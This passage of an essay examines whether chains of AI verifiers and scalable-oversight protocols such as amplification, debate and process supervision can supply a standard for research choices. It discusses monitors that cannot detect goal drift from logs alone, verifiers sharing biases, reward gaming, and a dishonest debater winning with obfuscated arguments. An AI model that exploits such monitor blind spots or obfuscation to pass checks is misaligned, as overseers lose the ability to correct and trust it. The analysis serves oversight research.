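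Another approach is to ask a language model what a person would find worth learning next. This works in practice, but it relies on human taste, and Herrmann and Schmidhuber doubt that it would help where human intuition offers no guidance.

Their own proposal starts from compression. A million digits of pi look random, but a short program can print them. The shortest program that prints a million coin tosses, by contrast, is almost certainly about as long as the list of tosses. K^r(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints the data x within r steps. As r grows, the system can find cleverer programs, and K^r(x) falls. Each drop means the system has discovered some regularity in the data. Interestingness is the further drop that the system should expect if it keeps working.

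The main result is that the chance of another discovery depends mostly on how long ago the last one came. If the system has examined models up to a complexity of t bits and made its last discovery at m bits, the probability of another is about 2^−(t−m), ignoring a smaller correction. Ten more bits without a discovery cut the chance by a factor of about a thousand. The size and number of earlier discoveries hardly matter. A system with no other information should therefore work on whatever produced a discovery most recently.

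That result depends on what the system assumes about the world, much as the value of the head's question depends on her probabilities. If random typing produced the data directly, little further compression is likely. If random typing produced programs and the programs produced the data, the expected progress is much larger. If data that programs can produce quickly are more probable, the chance of another discovery is close to zero, because the system would already have found a quick explanation. Herrmann and Schmidhuber also ran every program up to a certain length in three very simple computing systems, about 2.3 billion programs in one case. Recent progress did tend to predict further progress, and the third assumption, the most pessimistic, gave better prospects than it does in theory. They suspect that for richer subjects, such as biology or the climate, a long history of discovery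 is a better guide to future progress than the date of the last discovery.

This is a better theory of what a machine can still learn than chasing novelty, but it is less convincing as a theory of which questions are worth asking. A railway timetable from 1911 may contain many undiscovered patterns that nobody needs. A rule of following recent progress might also have kept an assistant of Farr's working on the elevation tables for as long as they yielded patterns.

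### Would a richer model of goals settle it?

Someone might object that generation looks special only because current systems understand so poorly what people want. A system with a full model of human goals could calculate the value of any question that anyone could write down. Generation would then consist of evaluating the possible questions and searching for the best one.

Bisht and colleagues come close to this position. They want AI scientists to keep a lasting, revisable record of hypotheses and of objectives that change during an investigation, to add hypotheses when they find an anomaly, and to choose each experiment by how much information it is expected to yield. Chen and colleagues cite the paper as a call for this instead of better verifiers, but in its current version Bisht and colleagues call for both, and recommend scientific simulators as verifiers in training.

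A good enough evaluator of questions could be used to train a generator of questions, even though there are too many possible questions to score them all. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10^40 strings of ten words. The possible proofs of a theorem are also too numerous to list, but AI systems have learned to find proofs because they were trained with a checker that verifies whether each attempt succeeds.

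The list of hypotheses is a harder problem. The value of a question depends on the states that the system thinks possible. If Farr's list had contained only different kinds of bad air, every question about water would have had no value, however well he understood that Londoners wanted to live. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, redistributes probability among hypotheses already on the list. It does not supply a new one or determine how much probability a new one should get. A system can reserve some probability for "something I haven't thought of", and an anomaly can prompt it to look. What it finds then depends on its ability to invent hypotheses, which a better model of goals would not improve. The objection fails in this respect, although it may well be right about the many questions that use concepts people already have.

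Goals are a separate difficulty because they can change during research. The chemist who began by wanting conductivity may learn from a failed experiment that she should have wanted a stable boundary with the electrode, and a rich enough model might predict that change of mind. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) considers the extreme case of an AI system that understands human values perfectly, and argues that such a system would be a welcome source of proposals but could not replace people's choice of research questions. Similarly, even if an AI system could predict an election with certainty, announcing the winner would not replace voting, because the result gets its authority from the citizens who deliberate and vote.

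That reply is about who is entitled to choose, and it leaves open the possibility that the system might choose well. It is most persuasive where a community actually deliberates. The objection it answers starts from the observation that scientists and funders already pick most research questions with little input from the people affected, and the laboratory head was going to decide between A and B on her own.

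## Can AI verifiers that check one another supply a missing standard?

In choosing between A and B, the laboratory head could have a second AI system check the first one's recommendation, and a third check the second one's checking. A verifier chain like this is easy to extend, because each new level requires only another run of a model. There is an old argument that she would not have much better grounds for funding A than when she began, even if the third system approved the second system's approval of A, though she might feel that she did.

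### The regress argument

Applied to her case, the argument has five premises:

1. The head has a reason to rely on a judge's verdict only if she has a reason to think the judge reliable on questions of that kind.
2. She can get that reason either by comparing the judge's verdicts with external ground truth or from another judge that vouches for it.
3. Nobody has external ground truth for the choice between A and B.
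4. Another judge's word gives her a reason only if she already has a reason to rely on that other judge.
5. Every chain she can build either ends at a judge that nothing vouches for or loops back to a judge already in it.

No number of levels will therefore give her a reason to rely on the recommendation. The recommendation may still be right, and all three systems may be excellent judges, but stacking them gives her no new reason to believe so.

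Reliabilists such as Alvin Goldman would reject premise 1. They hold that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, whether or not the believer can show that the process is reliable. A child can know that there is a dog in the garden without having tested her eyesight. But the head has to decide whether to use the chain, and a reliable judge does little to help her decide if she cannot tell it from an unreliable one.

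Premise 2 looks weaker. A judge can earn trust on questions that have known answers. If the first AI system had read the plans of a hundred finished studies and correctly predicted which results other laboratories would replicate, the head would have some reason to trust its view of A and B, although judging them is harder. But the replications came from outside the chain. So the argument does not rule out a trustworthy chain if something outside it has tested its members on questions like hers.

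### The problem of the criterion

Sextus Empiricus, a Greek sceptic who wrote around AD 200, observed that people who disagree about what is true need a criterion to settle the matter, then a proof that the criterion is good, and then a criterion for telling good proofs from bad. Roderick Chisholm revived the problem in *The Problem of the Criterion* (1973) by asking what we know and how we decide whether we know it. We seem to need a criterion to pick out real cases of knowledge, but we can test a criterion only on such cases.

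One way out is to stop at a foundation, something that people may accept without further support. Chisholm started from particular things he was sure he knew and kept only the criteria that agreed with them. He admitted that this begged the question, but thought every alternative did too. The head can do much the same: she is sure that a trial with no control group is a bad one, so she can plant that fault in a good proposal and see whether a judge notices, as in Leike's planted-flaw test. But a judge could catch every obvious fault and still be bad at ranking two sound proposals, and she has no clear cases to start from for that task.

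Coherentists hold instead that beliefs can support one another, as the answers in a crossword do. Each answer makes the ones that cross it more credible, and none of them has to come first. But a crossword also has clues, which come from outside the grid. Without the clues, many sets of words would fit equally well.

The remaining option is to let the reasons continue without end. Peter Klein defends this view, requiring only that another reason always be available, not that anyone state infinitely many. This is little help here because a real chain of verifiers stops when the money runs out, and a further level supplies another reason only if it adds something the earlier levels did not.

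### Hiring someone to check the checker

In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth (johnswentworth, 2023) draws on a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. In the comments, he imagines the client accepting that she must understand lines and colours better before she can judge the work. Instead of studying them, she proposes to hire somebody else to work out how to verify the drawing, and to verify that person's verification plan. Wentworth thinks this obviously won't work and that she needs to draw some lines herself.

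Jonathan Paulson replied that the argument proves far too much, because people delegate thinking they could not do themselves all the time, and it mostly goes well. The head of Apple could not design an iPhone alone, nor could the head of Boeing design an aircraft. Wentworth answered that delegation usually works for other reasons. The manager could have done any one piece of the job, or the product is standardised, or experts can spot other experts' mistakes even though the client can't. Patients are easily fooled by placebos, for example, but other doctors have some idea of which treatments could work. Wentworth's uncle, who runs a septic-tank business, paid for a custom app to track his customers. He could see that it was slow and full of bugs, but he had no way of picking a competent developer beforehand.

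Paulson seems to be right about delegation in general, but his examples are mostly products that either work or don't. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that John F. Kennedy could have offered a prize for a moon landing without knowing any rocketry, because he would have seen the astronauts land and come home. Louis XV had plenty of money but could not have bought a smallpox vaccine in the same way, because there was no standard way of finding out whether a medicine worked. The head's position is closer to the king's, because she can check some parts of the recommendation but nobody can show her that A was the better choice.

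Steven Byrnes objected that if people cannot recognise good research when they see it, human researchers are in trouble even without AI. Wentworth replied that the people who want to hand alignment research to AI usually haven't tried to understand the problem very deeply. The participant who had brought up the moon landing made a similar objection, and Wentworth answered that people become better at checking work on a subject as they understand it better. That may be the most practical point in the exchange. A head who spends a month on proposal B's question will be a better judge of both proposals, but may learn very little by spending that month adding verifiers instead.

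### Verifiers that read the same record

*The Ineliminable Anchor* formalises one part of the regress argument in a short proof. The proof considers a system that works towards a goal set by the people it serves and leaves a record of every input, state, output and log that the system can read. Drift occurs when the goal the system pursues departs from the goal those people set. A monitor reads only the record and returns "drift" or "no drift".

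A run consists of a record, σ, and the rest of the world, E. Suppose two possible runs, (σ, E) and (σ, E′), have the same record, but the right verdict is "no drift" for the first and "drift" for the second. The monitor's verdict, M(σ), depends only on the record, so it is the same for both runs and must be wrong about one of them.

Suppose a second monitor, N, reads the record and also checks M's verdict. Since σ already determines M's verdict, N's verdict also depends only on σ, and N will also be wrong about one of the runs. The same holds for any number of further monitors and for any vote among them. Proposition 1 of *The Ineliminable Anchor* is that no monitor that reads only the record can be right about both runs, and that adding more such monitors does not help. Randomizing the verdict would not help either. A monitor that returned "no drift" with probability q would be right about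 the first run with probability q and about the second with probability 1 − q, and these cannot both be 1.

The paper's example is a coding agent told to update service *a*. The agent reaches its target through an alias, and a hidden table determines whether the alias leads to *a* or to another service. Everything the agent reads is the same either way, so nobody could tell from the log whether it updated the right service. An authenticated identity for the target would show which service it was.

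Anyone who applies the proposition to a new task must first show that such a pair exists. One is easy to find for the head's choice. Two laboratories receive the same proposals and run the same AI systems, which write the same reasoning and recommend A. One laboratory's owners want dependable tools for today's models, and the other's want to change how the field thinks. If neither file includes what the owners want, a verifier that reads only the file can't be right for both laboratories. If the owners write their purpose into the file, the two files differ and the laboratories no longer form such a pair, so a verifier may be able to check the recommendation against that purpose.

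The proposition covers only verdicts that must be right every time, so it doesn't rule out a monitor that is very accurate on average. According to an audit that *The Ineliminable Anchor* cites, about one biomedical paper in 277 early in 2026 cited a work that does not exist. A monitor that approved every paper's references without reading them would be right for about 276 papers in 277, which would be good enough for many purposes. But we know this only because the auditors looked the references up. Somebody still has to find out how often a statistical check fails.

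Mathematical logic has a chain of checkers in which each level is stronger than the last. Gödel proved that a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic, with rules that a machine could list, cannot prove its own consistency. In 1939 Alan Turing studied the stronger systems produced by adding the consistency statement as a new axiom and repeating the step. If each step is well chosen, every true statement of a certain basic kind becomes provable at some point in the chain. But no mechanical test can always tell which ways of continuing are valid. *The Ineliminable Anchor* takes this as an early sign that rule-following systems need something from outside, though the result doesn't show that people could always choose correctly either.

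### What more computation can add

The best reply is that a record can imply far more than anyone has yet worked out from it. In 1644 Marin Mersenne listed 2^67 − 1 as a prime number. In 1903 Frank Nelson Cole showed the American Mathematical Society that it equals 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287. The number's definition had always determined whether it was prime, so settling the question took calculation rather than new information.

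Proposition 1 doesn't rule out this sort of progress, because whether 2^67 − 1 is prime has the same answer in every possible world. Much of the head's file is similar. Proposal A's statistical design may be too weak to detect the effect it describes, or the proposal may give a sample of 40 models on page 3 and rely on 400 on page 17. A second AI system might notice a contradiction like this that the first one missed, and once it had pointed to the two pages, the head could see the problem for herself. Debate and recursive critique, in which AI systems argue about or criticise one another's work in front of a person, depend on faults being easier to recognise than to find.

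Simon Fischer made a related objection in the discussion of Wentworth's post. He argued that if people could never benefit from work they couldn't do themselves, that would prove P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Most computer scientists think this is false. Wentworth replied that complexity theory starts with an exactly specified problem, while in practice delegation mostly fails because the specification doesn't match what the client wants.

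People have written a great deal about which research matters and why, but they disagree, and capable people have argued both for steady, practical work and for bold theory. This is a problem for a bolder version of the reply, which holds that the standard is already in that writing and that a long enough chain of language models trained on it could perhaps work out how the head ought to choose. The chain might well state her aims better than she could, and more computation can show what follows from either view. But the chain needs a rule to choose between the views, and the same writing contains many such rules.

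### When verifiers make the same mistakes

Even for questions with correct answers, extra verifiers help much less if they tend to be wrong about the same cases. Suppose each verifier is wrong about a yes-or-no question 30 per cent of the time. If the errors of three verifiers are independent, the probability that all three err is 0.3³ = 0.027, and the probability that exactly two err is 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 = 0.189. The majority is therefore wrong 21.6 per cent of the time, and with independent errors a large enough panel will almost never be wrong.

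Now suppose that 20 per cent of cases contain a trap that catches every verifier, perhaps because they all learned from the same human ratings. On the other cases, each verifier errs independently 12.5 per cent of the time. Each is still wrong 30 per cent of the time overall, since 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.3, so testing them one at a time would reveal no difference. The majority does much worse, however:

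| Number of verifiers | Majority wrong, independent errors | Majority wrong, shared trap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 21.6% | 23.4% |
| 5 | 16.3% | 21.3% |
| 11 | 7.8% | 20.1% |
| 101 | about 0.001% | 20.0% |

The same thing happens when each level in a chain looks for a serious flaw that the levels below missed. If each level independently misses 30 per cent of flaws, 2.7 per cent get past three levels. With the shared trap, 20.2 per cent get past them.

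The shared trap also makes a panel look better than it is. Three verifiers with independent errors all agree in 37 per cent of cases and are wrong in about 7 per cent of those. With the trap, they all agree in 74 per cent of cases and are wrong in 27 per cent of those. If the head judged the two panels by how often their members agreed, she would choose the worse one.

The 20 per cent figure is only an illustration, and the head cannot work out the true figure for her own systems from their verdicts alone. But there is evidence that shared biases exist. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) tested reward models, which predict human ratings, by attaching random confidence scores to answers. The reward models systematically favoured answers with high scores, even when the answers were otherwise identical. A whole chain trained with such models could easily acquire the same bias towards confident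 claims.

### Two hierarchies that both pass their own checks

Suppose two companies each sell the head an oversight hierarchy, and the two hierarchies agree on the proposals' marks out of ten. For tractability (how likely the work is to succeed), A gets 9 and B gets 4. For importance, A gets 5 and B gets 9. The first company has told its systems to give 70 per cent of the weight to tractability, and the second has told its systems to give 70 per cent to importance.

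| Weighting | Proposal A | Proposal B | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% tractability, 30% importance | 7.8 | 5.5 | Fund A |
| 30% tractability, 70% importance | 6.2 | 7.5 | Fund B |

In each hierarchy, a second system checks that the first read the whole file, used the right weights, did the arithmetic correctly and would give the same answer if it read the proposals in the other order. A third system checks that the second carried out these checks properly. Every check passes and each hierarchy is internally consistent, but one recommends that the head fund A and the other recommends B.

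She could have the two hierarchies check each other, which would help if one had misread a proposal. Here they agree about every mark, so each can fault only the other's weighting. She could weight both qualities equally, in which case A wins by 7 to 6.5, but that is a third weighting, and no verifier has shown that it is correct. For a realist about value, one of the weightings may be right, but nothing in either hierarchy would show which.

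Critics of coherentism in philosophy make the same objection, that incompatible systems of belief can be equally coherent. If her laboratory's charter puts dependable tools first, the head still has a reason to prefer the first hierarchy, but that reason comes from the charter, and she would have had it before she bought either product. The weighting may also be hard to see in practice, because nobody needs to have entered "70 per cent" explicitly. A company might have trained its systems on ratings from people who happened to like feasible-sounding plans, and every level could then apply that preference without anyone having chosen it.

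### Stronger and weaker signals

If checks differ in strength, it matters which kinds a chain contains. The ranking of signals by Chen and colleagues has four levels:

| Signal | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Formal verifier | Proof checkers, type systems | Applies to few tasks |
| Execution feedback | Software tests, benchmarks | Work can pass and still be wrong |
| Learned judge | Reward models, AI judges | No better than the judge, and open to gaming |
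| Self-assessment | A model's confidence, or agreement among its own answers | Cheapest to get and easiest to game |

They observe that AI systems have improved themselves most where the signal is strong, though they present this as a qualitative pattern, not a measured law. Training can fail even with a strong signal. In one study they cite, models were trained on code with a real pass-or-fail test as the reward, and their performance rose and then collapsed within the same run, sometimes almost to zero.

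In their survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that feedback becomes more vulnerable to correlated errors and gaming as it depends less on independent evidence. They also warn that models and their evaluators may adapt to one another while performance by any independent measure stays flat or gets worse.

Nobody has written tests or a formal specification for choosing between proposals A and B, so a chain that judges them consists entirely of learned judges and self-assessment. Adding another AI judge does not give the chain a formal check. Researchers have nevertheless begun to train AI judges to evaluate other judges, and Chen and colleagues consider it an open question whether repeating this process converges or compounds the original bias.

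### Models that mark their own work

The simplest chain is a single model that keeps revising its own answer. In *The Mirror Loop*, DeVilling (2025) gave three small models from 2024 problems in arithmetic, code, explanation and reflection. In each of 144 sequences, a model tried to improve its previous answer over ten rounds. The main measure was edit distance, roughly the share of the text that changed between rounds. In the sequences with no outside help, edit distance fell by 55 per cent, from 0.193 in the early rounds to 0.087 in rounds six and seven.

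A model that had found the right answer would also stop making changes. But accuracy on the arithmetic and coding problems, which had answers, stayed level or fell slightly, so the models were mostly settling on what they already had. In half of the sequences, the model received one outside check in the third round, such as a single calculation. The amount of change then rose by 28 per cent, from 0.148 to 0.190. Chen and colleagues describe this as restoring forward movement, but the increase shows only that the models rewrote more after the check, not that their answers improved.

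Training a model on its own judgements can improve its answers more than having it reread them. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), from researchers at Meta, had a model write several answers to each request, score them, and then learn to prefer the ones it had scored highest. After three rounds of training, its answers beat those of GPT-4 Turbo in about 20 per cent of comparisons, up from about 10 per cent. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) extended this into a small chain of verifiers, in which a smaller model wrote answers, judged them, and then judged its own judgements. Its score on the same benchmark rose from 22.9 to 39.4 per cent.

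However, it started with a human standard, because the first model had learned what a good answer looks like from human-written examples and human rankings. The benchmark's judge was a version of GPT-4, which people had chosen because its verdicts tend to match human preferences. The experiments are good evidence that a chain can build on a standard people have supplied, but they provide little evidence about whether a chain could have found that standard itself.

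Self-marking also has a characteristic fault, which *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) examines in detail. In one common method, a model attempts a problem many times and treats its most frequent answer as correct. Suppose it makes ten attempts at a sum whose answer is 15. Seven attempts give 12, two give 15 and one gives 20. The method rewards the seven wrong attempts but not the two right ones, so nine of the ten reward decisions are mistaken. If the model had been more confident and given 12 nine times and 15 once, all ten would have been mistaken. The training signal is therefore least accurate when the model is most confident in a wrong answer, and each round of training makes the model more confident.

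Tan and colleagues then trained a small model on arithmetic while deliberately adding errors to its rewards. Rewarding wrong answers did more damage than failing to reward right ones. Replacing the vote with an AI judge weakened the link between confidence and reward overall, but it could remain strong for wrong answers.

Their remedy was to pool the answers of several different models and treat disagreement among them as a warning. This performed 6.2 per cent better than the best self-marking method and came within 3.6 per cent of training with the true answers. That is impressive for a method that never saw those answers, and it shows that a varied group of verifiers can do much better than one model alone. But the problems had true answers, and the models had to produce the right one often enough for it to be identified by a vote. Tan and colleagues could also compare the rewards with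 the true answers to learn which method worked.

### An AI system that builds the verifier

If people supply the standard, AI systems may still be able to build the verifier that applies it. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*. Their Universal Verifier uses screenshots of an AI agent's work on the web to judge whether the agent completed its task. One agent, for instance, had to find the best men's face wash according to a magazine and then buy it. They measured the verifier's quality by its agreement with human labels, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect.

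A human expert worked on the verifier for three weeks, over 32 experiments, and reached a kappa of about 0.7. The researchers then deleted the verifier's roughly 2,000 lines of instructions and had an AI research agent write new ones. The agent finished in about a day, but kappa levelled off at around 0.55. It made small, cautious edits and missed the large structural changes that had helped the expert most. When the agent started from the expert's best version instead, it improved on that version.

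Even when the agent started from scratch, it had the expert's general design principles and could compare each draft with the human labels. The experiment therefore shows an AI system refining a verifier towards a target that people had already set. That target was also somewhat imprecise, since two human annotators judging a separate set of 106 runs agreed only moderately on whether each run had succeeded (kappa 0.53 to 0.57).

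Those annotators' revised judgements are some of the best evidence that a verifier can draw out what a record already contains. They first judged each run alone, then saw the Universal Verifier's verdict and reasons. They changed 16.6 per cent of their judgements about the outcome, nearly always from success to failure, after the verifier identified a failure they had missed. Some may have deferred to the verifier, but anyone could check the screenshots for the failures, much as anyone could multiply Cole's factors.

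### How science managed without a standard

The regress argument goes too far if it implies that science can't work. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, points out that people have repeatedly converged on truths that nobody knew or could have verified at the start. He suggests studying how they did it for ideas about training AI systems. In his account, people tested ideas against the world and reviewed one another's work. Some spent years on a problem in good faith and shared what they found. Markets also rewarded people for good ideas before the results were known.

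The history shows that a community need not begin with the standard it ends up with, but much of what Hubinger lists brings in information from outside the community. An experiment does so directly. A market does so with a delay, because investors expect that the ideas they back will eventually succeed or fail. Peer review is the closest of these practices to a verifier chain, and it is the one Hubinger trusts least. He points to the replication crisis, in which whole fields turned out to have published striking results that other researchers could not reproduce. Developers would also have to train AI systems to have good faith, and then find a way to tell whether they had succeeded.

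The history of the thermometer, told in Hasok Chang's *Inventing Temperature* (2004), supports Hubinger better than any of these. Early investigators could not check a thermometer against the true temperature, because they had no other way of measuring it. They began with the feeling of hot and cold, built instruments that mostly agreed with it, and came to trust the instruments over the feeling. In the 1840s Victor Regnault had to choose between types of thermometer without a better instrument to check them against, so he tested whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass gave different readings at high temperatures. Air thermometers agreed much more closely, even when he varied the density of the air inside, so he preferred them.

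Regnault used consistency to improve a standard that nobody could check directly, as a verifier chain is supposed to do. His method worked because each thermometer was in contact with the thing it measured. If air thermometers had measured temperature poorly, changing the density of the air inside them would probably have made them disagree. AI verifiers that read the same file and learned from the same ratings are more like a hundred copies of one thermometer, which would agree whether or not they were accurate.

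A chain that received some real-world results might do much better, even if most of its verdicts went untested. The head could give her chain the outcomes of the projects she funds, and it might learn over the years which kinds of plan tend to fail. Chen and colleagues note that no one has established how little outside evidence such a loop needs. Hubinger's account is also much less convincing for philosophy, where there are few experiments to run and no outcomes on which a market could pay out. Choosing between tractability and importance is more like philosophy than like measuring heat.

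## Where debate and task decomposition still depend on human judgement

Few researchers who work on scalable oversight propose a chain of verifiers made up only of AI systems. In the best-known protocols, AI systems do most of the checking, but a person answers at least one question and the systems learn from her answer. Her answer provides the standard that a chain of AI verifiers lacks on its own. Whether this helps the laboratory head depends on which questions reach the person and how well she can answer them.

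### Iterated amplification and HCH

In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed iterated amplification for tasks that nobody can demonstrate or judge unaided. A person splits a hard question into easier subquestions, puts each one to a copy of an AI model, and combines the replies into an answer. Developers then train the model to predict these combined answers. At first the model replies at random, so the person can answer only the questions she could have answered alone. Once the model learns to answer those, she can use its help to answer slightly harder questions, which the model then learns to answer too.

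In each round, H decides which subquestions to ask and how to combine the replies into an answer. Christiano and colleagues explain that the method needs her because it has no external objective. Her way of combining the replies implicitly defines a good answer, and it usually involves value judgements as well as facts. In their example of comparing two designs for a city's transport system, copies of X can estimate building costs and passenger numbers, but someone still has to decide which risks are acceptable and how to compare benefits to different groups.

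To save H's time, developers can train another model to imitate her decisions and let it do most of the coordinating. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) notes that a real person doesn't have to take part every time. But the model learned from H, so if she tends to undervalue quiet streets, it will too.

Christiano and colleagues tested the training method on five small computing problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. A short program stood in for the human. The model learned almost as quickly as it did with ordinary training, using between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question instead of tens of millions of correct answers. Each problem had a correct answer against which to check the model. The paper acknowledges that the experiments give no evidence about whether people can split up real questions.

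Paul Christiano calls the idealised limit of this process HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". In HCH, the head would have a machine that answers any question exactly as she would if she had the same machine. In effect, she consults copies of herself, who consult further copies. If each of them may ask ten questions and the tree has ten levels, it contains about 1.1 billion people. Together they could read everything ever written about lie detection. But because they are all copies of the head, they share any prejudice she has against speculative work.

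The definition of HCH also fails to determine a single answer unless the questions get smaller each time they are passed on. Suppose every copy passes on "A or B?" unchanged and repeats whatever answer comes back. Then "A" and "B" both fit the definition, because in either case each copy gives the answer she received. HCH can only produce an answer if somebody answers the smallest questions without help.

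### Recursive reward modelling

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike et al., 2018) proposes recursive reward modelling, in which the user evaluates work instead of coordinating it. Developers first train an agent on a task simple enough for a user to evaluate alone. That agent then helps the user evaluate a second agent's work on a harder task, perhaps by summarising it or checking one aspect of it. The second agent can help evaluate a third, and so on.

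One of the proposal's examples is an agent that runs experiments and writes research papers. Developers would train another agent to review whether the experiments were sound and whether each paper reports them accurately and is clear, novel and interesting. The reviewing agent can compare a paper with its data, but it has to learn which papers are interesting from a person's ratings, and it has no other standard for that part of the review.

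The user gives feedback at every level, though her share of the work shrinks as the hierarchy of agents grows. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* compares her to someone who instructs a company's chief executive and also teaches the managers how to assess their staff. The paper acknowledges that the user's list of things to check must be complete, because training may push an agent in any direction that nobody is checking. It also acknowledges that it is unclear whether one agent's small mistakes grow or fade as later agents learn with its help.

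### Supervising the reasoning

Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun argued in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022) that people should judge how an AI system reaches its answer. Under process supervision, a system learns from people's verdicts on its individual steps rather than from whether its final answer turned out well, as it would under outcome supervision. Process supervision suits decisions like the head's, where the outcome comes late or never, because people can assess the steps without waiting for it.

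In 2022, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared rewarding correct final answers with rewarding correct steps on school mathematics problems. Both methods produced about the same number of correct answers, but more of those answers rested on faulty reasoning when only the final answer was rewarded. A person can check a step in a mathematics problem. In a recommendation to fund A, one step might be that a dependable tool is worth more than a small chance of a new theory. A person can mark that step, but no more reliably than they can mark the whole recommendation.

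Ought, Stuhlmüller's organisation, developed factored evaluation, in which a judge compares two answers by asking smaller questions about them. Its *Delegating open-ended cognitive work* applies the method to a patient's choice between laser eye surgery and glasses. Two experts give her different lists of factors to consider, and she can't tell which list is better. But she can ask which factors come up in the ten most relevant Reddit posts, read the posts, and reward the expert who reported them more faithfully. She can't use more posts to settle the last subquestion, which is what she should decide given how the options compare on each factor.

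Ought tested the method with human experts and judges. In one case, a judge had to work out, without reading the article the experts had read, whether Project Habakkuk (a British wartime plan for an aircraft carrier made of ice and wood pulp) could have succeeded. For simplicity, the experiments began with questions that have right and wrong answers and left questions about what people ought to do for later.

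### Debate

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed that two AI systems argue in short turns before a human judge, who decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes the argument as eventually narrowing to a claim that is easy to verify. For example, if one system tells the head that proposal A's sample is large enough, the other can send her to the page that gives the sample size as 40 models, and she can decide after reading that one page.

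Irving and colleagues supported the idea with an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. A judge with limited time who reads a single proposed solution can handle problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to check. The same judge refereeing two perfect debaters can handle any problem in PSPACE, which covers everything a computer could solve with limited memory, however long it took. Most computer scientists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP.

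"AI Safety via Debate" reports an experiment with images of handwritten digits. A simple classifier that saw only a few pixels took the place of the human judge, while two agents tried to convince it that the image showed different digits. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent with six pixels, and from 48.2 to 85.2 per cent with four. The images were labelled, so the researchers knew which agent was right.

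### What the doubly-efficient debate theorem guarantees

The original analysis allowed the honest debater unlimited computing power, which no real system has. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, removed that assumption. They treat human judgement as a black box, which we can call J: a question goes in and a verdict comes out. Let M be a procedure that decides a yes-or-no problem in T steps, and that may at any step put a question of length l to J. If J always gives the same answer to the same question, there is a debate protocol with these properties:

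- The honest debater always wins, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.
- The honest debater needs time O(T log T), which is not much more than it takes to run M.
- The verifier needs time O(l log T) and puts O(1) questions to J.

O(T log T) means at most a fixed multiple of T log T, and O(1) means a number that does not grow with T. The protocol also lets the verifier cross-examine separate copies of the debaters that cannot communicate with each other.

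In the protocol, one debater claims that M's output is "yes" and writes out every step of M. The other points to a step it says is wrong. The verifier looks only at that step and the few earlier entries it depends on. If the step requires human judgement, the verifier asks a person. When M's true output is "no", any transcript that ends in "yes" must contain a mistake, and the honest opponent can find it by running M. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of an AI system that drafts long legal contracts. A human rater would need to read only a small, fixed number of sentences, however long the contract was.

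People give different answers to the same question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow for this by letting J, which represents human judgement, answer at random, as if each question went to a randomly chosen person. They then require M, the procedure that consults J, to be K-Lipschitz, meaning that if the probabilities of J's answers change by at most δ, the probability that M outputs "yes" must change by less than Kδ. The honest debater wins with probability at least 3/5, and the verifier asks J O(K²) questions, which is a constant number only if K is constant. Every procedure of T steps meets the condition with a K proportional to T, so for the procedures most sensitive to changes in J's answers, the theorem guarantees no reduction in the number of questions people must answer.

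One of their examples is a review of whether caffeine helps students learn. Suppose a debater excludes a study and predicts that three-quarters of people would find a clear flaw in its methods. If the opponent objects, the verifier asks human raters, and the first debater wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to three-quarters. The tolerance is so strict that, with the constants in the published protocol, the verifier would need about 20 million ratings even when K is 1. Proofs of this kind rarely aim for small constants, and a version the researchers formalised in Lean uses different ones, but a constant number of questions could still be far too many to ask in practice.

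The theorem reduces how much human judgement is needed but takes the quality of that judgement as given. By definition, the right answer is whatever M outputs when J answers its questions. If J's people tend to underrate speculative research, so will M, and the debater that correctly predicts their bias will count as the honest one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether their results extend to a J that answers some questions wrongly. The theorem also assumes that a person with enough time could check every step of the argument. People answer questions only while the debaters are in training. Afterwards, one system's answer stands unless the other points out a flaw.

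### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Debate can also fail if an honest debater knows that an argument is wrong but can't find the mistake. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano observed this in 2020, in debates between people over counterintuitive physics questions. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes how the debater with the wrong answer could build long, complicated arguments that the other couldn't rebut briefly. Barnes and Christiano called these obfuscated arguments.

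A standard example is testing whether a number is prime, and Mersenne's number 2^67 − 1 shows the difficulty. Édouard Lucas proved in 1876 that it was not prime, but his method did not reveal a factor, and Cole found the factors only in 1903. In a debate held in 1890, one side might have claimed that the number was prime. If it is not, it must have a factor below about 12 billion, so the debater divides the numbers up to that limit into 12 ranges and claims that each contains no factor. The honest opponent knows from Lucas's proof that at least one of the 12 claims is false, but he doesn't know which, and the other debater may not know either. The rules require the opponent to dispute one claim, and he will probably choose a true one and lose.

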